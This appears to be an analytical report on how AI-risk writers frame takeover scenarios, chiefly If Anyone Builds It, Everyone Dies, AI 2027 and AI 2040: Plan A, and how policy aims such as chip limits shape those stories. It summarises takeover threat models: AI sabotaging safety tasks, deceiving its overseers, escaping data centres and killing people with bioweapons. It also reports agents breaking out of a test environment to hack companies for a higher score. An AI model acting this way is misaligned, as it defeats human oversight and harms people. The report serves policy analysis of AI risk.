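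Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also reject the idea that AI will suddenly become powerful enough to take over. They note that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off like a tool but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, during which people will find faults and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that slow progress wouldn't remove the danger, comparing AI to hostile dragons that will roast you once they grow up, however long that takes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer to live with.

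Readers who defended the book argued that anyone discussing systems that don't exist yet has to rely partly on logic. One wrote that if a person can already think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a much more capable AI could do the same. This reader also complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, sceptics call the experiment artificial.

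This defence is reasonable for an illustration but weaker for the book's title, which predicts that everyone will die. But parts of the story can be tested, which the critics are too quick to deny. Researchers can test whether alarms keep working on existing models as their ways of reasoning change, and whether abilities arrive smoothly or in leaps from one model to the next. If the alarms kept working and the abilities arrived smoothly, the Sable story would be harder to believe.

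### AI 2027 as a best guess

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI to help build the next. China steals the second generation, Agent-2, in February 2027. By September, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has aims of its own. The safety team becomes suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been using some of its intelligence to sabotage them. The company's oversight committee must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the reader picks one of two endings.

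In the "Race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the US government by giving excellent advice. The American and Chinese AIs encourage an arms race that fills both countries with robot factories. Then they negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them both with a single new AI. The new AI secretly serves the old ones and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

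In the "Slowdown" ending, the US government slows research and puts more effort into making AI safe. People stay in control, but power ends up concentrated among those who own or control the AI.

In AI 2027's Race ending, Agent-4 never breaks out of its data centre, because its makers keep giving it more responsibility. The takeover happens mostly through delegation, which the deceptive AI encourages. A post on MIRI's site disputes this choice. Its author expects Agent-4 to escape as a precaution, partly because it will have read AI 2027 and seen how easily a committee could shut it down.

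In an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo said AI 2027 was his team's best guess at what would happen, written with no particular lesson in mind. He contrasted this with most fiction, which people write to entertain or to prove a point. At a workshop he attended in 2019, he and some other participants wrote dated timelines, while others wrote about a day in the life of a character in 2035. Once the team had a draft of AI 2027, Alexander rewrote it several times to make it more engaging.

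The AI Futures Project's working method fits the view that it did not fix the message of its scenario in advance, because the method left room for surprises. The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. It also took comments from more than 100 people and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Some of the exercises surprised the team. In one, a player suggested using advanced AI to build reliable lie detectors. These made treaties easier to enforce, but they also led to a coup after the president began testing people's loyalty.

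AI 2027 can also be refuted in a way that Sable can't, because its events have dates. The group has since added corrections to its website, including one in July 2025 that moved its median forecast for AI that outperforms the best human coders back by 1.5 years. But AI 2027 describes its forecasts up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, and it compares predicting the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. So if the early forecasts prove accurate, readers may find the takeover more credible than they should.

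Kokotajlo's claim covers the story's content, but the style was openly chosen for effect. The website credits Alexander with "the fun parts of the story" and the other authors with the boring ones. Alexander was rewriting the text in the same months that the others were revising it in response to comments, so an outsider can't be sure that no event was changed to make the story read better.

Kokotajlo also told Sun that he wanted people to notice the danger and steer away from it, and compared AI companies to a bus driver heading for a cliff. He worried that companies would quote the scenario to investors, or use it to excuse cutting corners on safety. This is consistent with his account, because someone can publish a forecast hoping to change minds without altering the forecast for that purpose.

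### Why the story moves so fast

A more technical explanation for some of the drama comes from the post on MIRI's site. The team kept asking what was most likely to happen next, and this tends to produce a story that is faster and smoother than real life. Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year. Picking the likeliest outcome for every stage gives a project that takes 30 months. But the average is

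10 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12) = 48 months

and the chance of finishing all ten stages without a delay is only about 11%. No other single sequence of events is as likely as the smooth one, yet nearly nine projects in ten take longer.

The post's author thinks the most likely story has people losing control at the end of 2027, while the median is probably around 2030 or 2031. The early date can come from an honest method, but it also makes the scenario feel more urgent, and readers see the year in the title before they learn how it was chosen. In November 2025 the group added a note to its introduction saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later.

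A reviewer in Inference Magazine is more suspicious of AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario. The reviewer recommends reading it as both a forecast and speculative fiction, and thinks it looks like a "backwards rationalisation" of an intelligence explosion. The main disagreement is about how much AI coders would speed up AI research. By the reviewer's account, the scenario's method assumes that they would make it about five times as fast. The reviewer expects between 20% faster and three times as fast, because companies are short of chips for experiments. If 100 researchers already share too few chips, giving each more time to think of ideas won't produce more results.

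This is a serious objection to the forecast, since the speed of research determines how soon superintelligence arrives and how much time people have to react. But it's weak evidence that the team worked backwards. People who sincerely overestimated the value of AI coders would have written the same story, and the team published its estimates so that others could dispute them.

### The two endings

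The strongest argument that AI 2027's content was selected to persuade concerns its endings. The AI Futures Project wrote the Race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. It then returned to the committee's decision and wrote the Slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. The group says its work is not "a recommendation or exhortation", and it repeats in a box beside the endings that the Slowdown ending isn't a recommendation. In that box, however, it also writes that choosing to slow down is better than choosing to race.

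Some readers think the main scenario's layout recommends the good ending. One commentator calls the scenario an advocacy document because it puts the good ending behind a green button and the bad ending behind a red one. The story also includes enough detail for a White House official to imagine bringing computing power under central control and inviting outside oversight, as the government does in the good ending. The commentator means this as praise, and wishes more researchers would put a compelling story first and their supporting research on a secondary page. The comment is about the document's effect on readers, not its authors' intent.

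Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in the Inference Magazine review, makes nearly the opposite complaint. She says AI 2027 makes frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and hides the points at which people could act. That charge doesn't fit the text well, because its most prominent feature is a decision that could have gone the other way. If one member had changed sides, the 6–4 vote would have been a tie. Clara Collier preferred AI 2027 to the Sable story for a similar reason, saying that its humans fail for plausible human reasons and could have done otherwise.

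The post on MIRI's site calls only the Race ending realistic and criticizes the Slowdown ending for its "wildly optimistic miracles." Its author doubts that American and Chinese leaders would take misaligned AI as seriously as they do in that ending, and expects both countries to continue their research in secret while appearing to cooperate. The author also thinks that only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, which is a reason to be hard on a story in which a less drastic slowdown succeeds. But the AI Futures Project never claimed that the Slowdown ending was as likely as the Race ending.

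The team wanted to show something more hopeful, so it chose the Slowdown ending's outcome before writing the steps that lead to it. It said so openly, and working out how a good result might come about is legitimate. But the Race ending is a prediction of what happens next, while the Slowdown ending is an account of what would have to happen for people to stay in control. Because both appear as buttons under the same story, a reader can easily take them for forecasts of equal standing.

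Kokotajlo told Sun that the group was also working on its real recommendations and would illustrate them in another branch of AI 2027. He also wanted more branches, from his team and from other people, so that readers would stop mistaking one path for a certainty. The group later published a recommended plan as AI 2040.

### A power the authors left out

By its own account, AI 2027 leaves out one takeover mechanism partly because of how readers would be likely to react. Agent-5 gains power through office politics and lobbying, not by hypnotising people through a screen. In a box on "superpersuasion", the AI Futures Project explains that it deliberately avoided claiming that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything, because such claims make people sceptical and because it wasn't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical person.

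Doubt about whether something is possible is a good reason to leave it out of a forecast. Expecting readers to be sceptical is a different kind of reason, and the box doesn't make clear which mattered more. AI 2027 adds that its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist, and that if anything it underestimates what superhuman persuasion could do. Like Yudkowsky with his nanotechnology example, it argues from the least that a powerful AI could manage. Readers who skip the box could easily conclude that AI 2027 predicts a takeover by lobbying, when its claim is that lobbying would be enough.

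## Do policy goals decide which threat is described?

MIRI, the group behind Sable, has also drawn up a plan for governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has drawn up one to delay superintelligence by about ten years. Each plan makes sense only if AI would take over in a way the plan could prevent, so its supporters have a reason to describe that kind of takeover. As Collier writes in her Asterisk review, "mildly different stories of AI takeover suggest substantively different research and policy agendas".

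Compute governance, which means tracking or limiting the chips and data centres used to train and run AI, works best against systems that can only be built in large, visible data centres. If someone could build the same system on a few gaming computers, inspectors would have nothing to find. A pause in developing more capable models works best if the danger arrives suddenly with one of those models. Neither policy does much about a ministry that is already handing its decisions to existing software.

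The table below matches five policies with mechanisms. It is this report's own analysis.

| Policy | Mechanism that justifies it | Mechanism it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Compute limits | Takeover by a system that only a large data centre could train | Takeover by a system that needs few chips; delegation to AI already in use |
| A pause | Sudden danger from a more capable model | Delegation to AI already in use |
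| Limits on AI doing AI research | An intelligence explosion | Danger that builds up through human research; delegation in the rest of the economy |
| Protection of model weights | Covert copying by the AI, or theft by a rival state | Takeover by an AI that stays in its developer's data centre |
| Rules on delegating decisions | Gradual delegation and dependence | Escape, or seizure by an AI that nobody put in charge |

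Policies match threats only loosely. A pause would give parliaments time to write rules on delegation, but people would go on depending on existing systems. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI were frozen at today's abilities, it would transform society over 20 years on the scale of the internet. In AI 2027, protecting weights could have stopped China from stealing Agent-2, but it could not have stopped Agent-4, which wins in the Race ending without escaping.

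*AI National Security Scenarios* lists the gradual displacement of people from decision-making as a separate danger from losing control to a rogue superintelligence. It also lists the decline of countries that adopt AI too slowly. A government that restricts delegation to AI to avoid displacement may be accepting more risk of decline, which governments also fear.

### MIRI's limit of eight chips

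In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They treat the number as approximate, writing "(say) eight" H100s (Nvidia chips that cost about $30,000 each) on the book's website, in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team, sets the limit at 16 H100s or their equivalent. It would also ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Companies could still run thousands of chips if inspectors had access to them.

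Both numbers are tiny compared with the more than 100,000 chips needed to train a cutting-edge AI, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the low figure by arguing that if the limit is too low, a few people can't finish interesting projects, but if it is too high, everyone would die. This argument always favours a lower number, so it can't explain why they chose eight instead of four.

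The low figure makes more sense as an allowance for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that trend held for eight years, a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take

100,000 ÷ 3⁸ = 100,000 ÷ 6,561 ≈ 15 chips

which is just under the treaty's limit. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system would need, so the sum can't show when takeover would become possible. It does show how quickly a limit on chips goes out of date.

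Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so they combine the limit with a ban on research into better algorithms. They concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. Even with the ban, a single discovery could weaken the limit. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues also admit that their treaty would not work if somebody succeeded with a different kind of AI that needed far fewer chips.

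For now, large-scale cheating is easy to detect. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that a secret data centre with 200,000 chips, hidden in a mountain and running on its own generators, would need about 20 tank trucks of diesel a day, and they say governments could probably find every relevant site as long as cutting-edge training takes more than 100,000 chips. Their policy therefore assumes that dangerous AI needs enormous data centres today but may not for long.

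Collier argues that the chip limit follows from a very specific set of beliefs. In this view, the danger is a single superintelligent AI that other systems can't monitor or counter, and that can improve its own code so much that the amount of hardware hardly matters. Someone who expects several competing AIs to improve over years, with plenty of warning, would not need such a low limit.

She is right about the number, but the case for a halt is broader. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one, so a government could agree without believing that everyone will die. They say openly that misalignment and takeover are their main reasons, but that a halt would also help with war, mass unemployment and the misuse of AI. "Others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment," they write. Those supporters would have little reason to want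 a limit of 16 chips, because so few chips couldn't cause mass unemployment. The limit makes sense only to someone who fears that a small, hidden project could build superintelligence.

### Plan A and the hidden chips

AI 2040: Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, begins with nearly the same threat as AI 2027. The world is heading for an uncontrolled intelligence explosion when an American president proposes a deal to China. The scenario assumes that the president is wise, but the Chinese government's behavior has to be believable.

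Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They build a registry of existing chips, using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move the chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites". Each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the scheme excludes phones and laptops, because it mainly covers specialist chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

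The group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It then assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this secret project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. The threat helps to set the plan's timetable, because the two countries have to make AI safe before a cheating country could catch up. They also have to finish before the treaty breaks down or cheap hardware becomes good enough to train dangerous AI.

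A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up LessWrong post by one of the planners, quotes a range from the plan's supplement of 0.1% to 1.4% for the hidden share of the world's AI computing power. The commenter also gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about 15 times the 100,000 chips that Yudkowsky and Soares use as their benchmark for cutting-edge training. The plan therefore accepts that a cheat could have enough hardware for a powerful model, and relies on the cheat being slower than everyone else or getting caught. One of the planners replied that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, and that a secret project can copy algorithms but not chips. This is why the plan lets the number of chips grow while holding algorithms back.

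Scher and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both fear a secret race to superintelligence, but they disagree about how far a small project could get. Scher and colleagues write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their proportion". They therefore want a limit of 16 chips, while the AI Futures Project would tolerate perhaps a million hidden ones. In the post on further research, the planners acknowledge that they had different intuitions about secret projects and are still very uncertain.

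In the online discussion of the plan, one critic complained that it treats giant data centres as the whole problem. Researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, so the critic wanted to restrict the spread of research, as governments restrict nuclear secrets. The AI Futures Project replied that the plan does slow the improvement of algorithms. But one of the plan's four principles is that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train AI so that outsiders can catch dangerous practices, and the same information might help someone build superintelligence. The group said it was open to stricter rules if politicians would support them, though restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

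Tom Davidson also objects that the plan adds "dry tinder". While the treaty holds, both countries would accumulate chips that they could use to race if it collapsed. The AI Futures Project responds by proposing to make the growth reversible. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or both could build their new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's chips without attacking its territory.

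These arguments are all about preventing a race to superintelligence, and Kokotajlo's ranking of the dangers explains why. In the 80,000 Hours summary, he lists five in rising order of concern: misuse by weak groups, job losses, a third world war, concentration of power, and loss of control. The plan treats gradual delegation very differently. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and people live well on a "citizen's dividend" paid for by AI. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep making ordinary policy.

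A willing handover to AIs that do what people want is not a takeover. But the plan depends on governments correctly judging that the AIs are aligned, because taking nuclear weapons back from a system that turned out to be misaligned would be very difficult. Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that gradual disempowerment would still worry people who don't expect an AI takeover.

Limiting AI research could even speed up delegation elsewhere. The summary's example of a useful early rule is making companies use 80% of their computing power for customers and 20% for research. Kokotajlo also says it would be better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. Both ideas make sense if the main danger is an intelligence explosion inside a company. But they would put more AI into hospitals, banks and ministries sooner, which is a drawback for anyone who mainly fears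 dependence on AI.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" describes much less of the threat. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), it appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, all from companies building frontier AI, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI abilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they don't ask for a slowdown now.

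The threat and the request fit closely, since both concern AI doing AI research. The letter doesn't mention a more dramatic example that had become public a week earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident didn't create the demand, because in June Anthropic and OpenAI had both raised the idea of international coordination to slow AI, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes.

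The letter also doesn't explain what an uncontrolled system would do. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi approves of this omission because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares objected that "emerging risks" could mean today's models breaking out of test environments or future machines covering the continents with factories. Thezvi agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" but defended it. He supports the letter but doesn't claim to have written it, so this is an informed reader's view of the drafters' intentions.

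Signatories' explanations suggest that the vagueness was useful, because they supported the same policy without agreeing on a threat. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear reaction. A Google DeepMind researcher who goes by Xerxes worried that nobody can test whether an AI will keep behaving well when it matters. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed a stop to AI development and looked forward to living alongside many superintelligences. A policy goal can therefore lead advocates to leave out the mechanism as well as to choose one.

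### Did the threat or the policy come first?

For MIRI, the threat came before the policy. Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 to build superintelligence and later turned against the idea. Collier traces MIRI's worldview to blog posts and papers written mostly between 2005 and 2008, which already contained the intelligence explosion, a superintelligence with alien goals, and extinction as the default result. At that time, Yudkowsky doubted that neural networks had much potential and imagined AI that people wrote by hand. A limit on 2024 chips would have made no sense to him, so he can't have invented the threat to justify it.

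Collier's account is useful because she is criticizing the book. She complains that Yudkowsky and Soares reached the same conclusions about modern AI that they had reached about a completely different technology. She also thinks they cite facts when these support their argument and fall back on pure reason when they don't. Her criticism allows for selective use of evidence, but it accuses them of being too attached to one threat, which is nearly the opposite of adjusting the threat to suit a policy.

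The AI Futures Project also described the threat before proposing a policy, releasing AI 2027 fifteen months before Plan A. The order is weaker evidence here than for MIRI, because the group was working on its recommendations soon after the forecast appeared, and its members may have had policies in mind while writing it.

Plan A promises very rapid economic growth, which should appeal to people who want AI to go faster. Alexander, who worked on the project, says that this result wasn't a requirement of the model, and that the rest of the team didn't seem very interested in it because they were trying to work out what had the best chance of keeping people alive. But he is sympathetic to the project, and a team can prefer a convenient answer without noticing.

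There is no documented case of one of these groups choosing a policy first and adopting a takeover story later to support it. An example would be an organisation that wanted to control chips because of trade rivalry with China, then began warning of AI takeover to justify the controls. Private discussions seldom become public, so the lack of a case doesn't prove that this never happens. The open letter is the closest case, though a milder one. If thezvi is right, the drafters chose how much of the threat to describe according to who would sign, though the signatories' fears were real.

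### The charge of self-interested alarm

Some critics think that people who warn about AI gain from frightening everyone. A company that leads the field might welcome rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or a slowdown that keeps it in front. The developer Simon Willison discusses the letter alongside a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic denied wanting to ban these models. A ban would remove a source of cheap competition. A Semafor journalist has a different complaint, that the AI safety movement "has used fear as a motivator", and cites AI 2027 as a clear example.

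The companies' supporters can reply that the rules would restrict the signatories' own work first. They can also point to the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would do better if they stopped together. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down would therefore ask for government help, because stopping alone would give a competitor the lead. A company that only wanted protection from competitors might ask for the same thing, so an outsider can't tell from the request which kind of company is making it.

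What a company gives up is more informative. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman said OpenAI had been forced to pause its own model training, and it was embarrassing for the company to admit the attack. This is some evidence that OpenAI was worried, though it had little choice once other companies were involved. It doesn't support any particular rule OpenAI might request.

The charge is harder to apply to MIRI and the AI Futures Project, which don't sell AI. They could still benefit from attention and influence, and MIRI's leaders have a book to sell. But Scher and colleagues list drawbacks of the treaty they propose, including lost benefits from AI, damage to financial markets and a risk of authoritarian abuse. The AI Futures Project gives Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if the plan is carried out. People who cared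 only about promoting the plan would probably have left out those estimates.

The Semafor journalist asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message would be a better sales pitch. He replied that the goal was careful analysis and that the group would probably annoy a lot of people with "clumsy framing". In Axios' *First look*, he said it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. He is describing his own motives, though his account fits a plan that asks its most important reader, the US government, to share control of AI with China.

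Even if the companies were shown to have a self-interested motive for describing a threat, the threat could still be real. One way to check their motives is to see whether they support rules that would lose them customers, such as limits on how far a hospital or ministry may rely on AI. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" don't ask for such rules. Self-interest would explain that, but so would a sincere belief that an intelligence explosion is the more urgent danger.

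## What is left out so as to seem neither alarmist nor complacent?

Listeners may dismiss someone who warns about AI takeover as a crank if the mechanism he describes sounds strange or extreme, but if it sounds mild, they may decide that AI is an ordinary industry that needs a little more regulation. An advocate who mainly worries about looking like a crank will be tempted to leave out the strangest dangers, including some that he takes seriously.

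Scott Alexander explains the first reaction in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Astral Codex Ten. People often hear that some neglected trend will ruin civilisation, such as falling sperm counts, dying bees or collapsing birth rates. Any of these would change everything if true, but hardly anyone has time to investigate them all, so most people wait for firmer evidence. Alexander thinks this habit has prevented many overreactions like the panic about overpopulation, which led to millions of forced sterilisations, but he also blames it for leaving the United States unprepared for Covid. A listener who dismisses a story about engineered plagues may therefore be applying a sensible rule about speculative disasters without having considered the argument about AI.

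Nate Soares describes the opposite failure in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was already worried about superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", and thought this could start within three years. The guests' example was a real danger but involved no takeover, and it made them sound less concerned than the official they hoped to alarm. Soares tells the story to support his own argument, and one dinner is little evidence about other officials.

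### What the Plan A team moved or left unnamed

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, its recommended route to superintelligence by 2040, ends with people and AIs dividing up the stars. In his July 2026 introduction to the plan on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the team took this part out of the main text because they worried that Washington policymakers "would get weirded out" by a discussion of which type of auction should allocate galaxies. The material is still available in an epilogue and a supplement, and it concerns the far future rather than a takeover mechanism.

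Alexander also leaves out some dangers. He warns that someone could use the technology behind cancer cures to make bioweapons, or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), or "things I won't mention because you'll accuse them of being implausible". He doesn't suggest that he finds the unnamed dangers unlikely himself, but readers can't judge their plausibility as they can with the galaxy auctions. He is writing about people misusing technology, so these aren't strictly takeover mechanisms either, though a hostile AI could presumably build the same weapons.

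Some other changes affected only the wording. Someone warned Alexander against the term "UBI" (universal basic income), so he writes "citizen's dividend". In an earlier draft he called the plan's middle course the "Golden Path", but "the more dignified team members" removed the name. He also stayed off the list of co-authors, partly so that he could discuss the plan in his own way "with less PR blowback". He can therefore write on his blog that the choice is between cancer cures in 2035 and "nanobots eating the solar system in 2033" without the AI Futures Project having to defend that claim to a Senate office.

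None of this shows that the group is hiding how it expects AI to take over. The closest case is superhuman persuasion, which the group left out of AI 2027 partly because readers would be sceptical, but it explained that decision in a box beside the story.

### Saving credibility or spending it

Advocates who want to keep the trust of officials and academics tend to start with harms their listeners already recognise, such as bioweapons or hacking, and to ask for modest rules. Alexander, who counts himself among the moderates, jokes that his own message amounts to urging OpenAI to be "25% more transparent or whatever". His review describes moderates as people who put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30%, and who also worry that humanity might fade into the background, as kings and nobles did. He puts MIRI's estimate at around 95–99%, so someone who thinks disaster is 10% likely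 can sound calmer than MIRI without hiding anything.

He adds that both sides believe what they say and don't want to adjust it for publicity, but each also thinks its own message is the better publicity. This makes it hard to tell when people are choosing what to say in order to persuade, because a moderate who believes the dangers are moderate and one who is being tactful will say the same things.

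MIRI (2024) set out the opposite approach in its communications strategy. Several people had advised its communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay within the range of opinions that politicians consider respectable, and "hoard status and credibility points" without spending any on being weird. MIRI refused, giving three reasons. First, other groups already take the pragmatic route, and many of their staff agree with MIRI in private but say "the watered-down version" in public. Second, audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it thinks nobody will do that unless they understand that the alternative is everyone's death. It accepts that some officials may stop inviting its staff.

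If MIRI is right about the other groups, they commonly choose what to say for its persuasive effect. But MIRI names nobody and gives no figures, and it has an interest in presenting itself as the honest one. Its claim about manipulation is also about effectiveness, so it is choosing plain speech partly because it expects plain speech to work.

Soares advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares blamed the bill's mildness. He argues that politicians treated it as red tape for a promising industry, and that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He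 concedes that the outcome fits both views and so can't settle the disagreement.

He finds better evidence in the advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five gave strong praise while one gave a qualified statement. Most of the elected officials and people working in AI they approached declined to comment. To his credit, he reports these refusals himself, but they came from the two groups whose public support would matter most. An endorsement also commits a person to less than a vote does. His friend from SB 1047 found the praise surprising, and pointed out that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

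Advocates who are blunt about the outcome of an AI takeover may still be less direct about its mechanism. *Book Review*, from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess that a superintelligence would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". Yet the Sable story in their book relies mostly on hacking, stolen cryptocurrency and an engineered disease. The book states the guess openly, but readers are more likely to remember the disease, a cold that causes cancer. MIRI had planned from the start to put "nuance and complexity" in an online reference because a short popular book would have no room for it.

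Transformer's reviewer agrees with much of Yudkowsky and Soares's book but thinks its style undermines its warning. The reviewer complains that they described their policies "in the most shocking way possible", with talk of bombing data centres, when they could have noted that threats of force implicitly back all international agreements. Alexander would have written only that governments should follow the standard arms-control playbook. Either change would have made the same policy sound less alarming, but some readers would have learned only later that the playbook includes air strikes.

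### What briefers of lawmakers report

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has tried the blunt approach with British politicians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser García Martínez (2025), describes meetings between late 2024 and May 2025. Most of the politicians had used chatbots only for simple tasks, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

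García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk. Listeners ask how, and she doesn't think she has the authority to convince them alone. Talk of an AI escaping containment can also "seem abrupt" at that stage. She starts instead with the 2023 extinction statement and lets the politician read the list of signatories, which includes Nobel laureates and the heads of the leading companies. She then explains how developers train AI and why they can't fully control it. She therefore presents the most extreme outcome first and leaves the takeover mechanism until the listener is ready for it. She chooses this approach for its effect, but it changes the order of the briefing more than its content.

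The campaign's supporting statement begins by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called for action on the risk of extinction. Staffers and MPs who saw it early on all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed by May 2025 signed. Her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) puts the total at over 100 by February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 125 UK lawmakers backed the campaign.

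The signatures show that the word "extinction" doesn't frighten off every politician. It's harder to say how much they show about takeover, because the statement doesn't explain how an AI would gain control. It attributes the extinction warning to other people, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks for binding regulation that it says the government had already promised. No one offered a milder text to a similar group of lawmakers for comparison. By García Martínez's account, supporters also began recruiting colleagues once there were 40 or 50 of them, and constituents wrote to their MPs. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts more than 10,000 emails from the group's British subscribers. Many later signatures may therefore owe as much to colleagues and voters as to the wording.

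Signing is also easier than legislating. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills, which individual members propose without government backing, very rarely become law.

In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, hath and an advocate who writes as Orpheus discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus expected staffers to laugh at extinction as science fiction, but found them open-minded. Some said they were already worried about "SkyNet-like AIs". Even so, Orpheus usually mentioned loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI only as part of a longer list of threats, and would emphasise them more if doing it again.

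Orpheus, an advocate, admits to playing down the takeover mechanisms to an audience that seems to have been readier to hear about them than expected. Orpheus doesn't explain why, but complains that the culture among Washington's AI safety advocates discouraged people from saying directly what they believed, and reports that one prominent figure advised against holding the meetings at all. Other advocates had some grounds for caution, since Orpheus grants that some of them would lose influence if they were fully direct.

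Both briefers warn that politicians and their staff are polite to everyone, so a friendly meeting means little. They look instead for introductions to colleagues or requests for further help. By that standard, Orpheus found only about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and could help with legislation.

What sounds alarmist can also change quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company about "incidents of AI models going rogue", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An advocate who used that phrase in 2023 might have worried about sounding sensational.

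### Warnings that name no mechanism

The organisers of the 2023 statement on AI risk used the word "extinction" without putting off respectable signatories. The statement is a single sentence that ranks the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that it was kept to 22 words to unite experts who disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". A letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and few people from the leading laboratories signed it. The statement included no request that specific, and the heads of three of those laboratories signed it.

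The preamble also attributes the brevity to the fact that people find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks". Hendrycks called the letter a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Admitting to the worry at all put their credibility at risk, and naming a mechanism would have given each of them something to object to.

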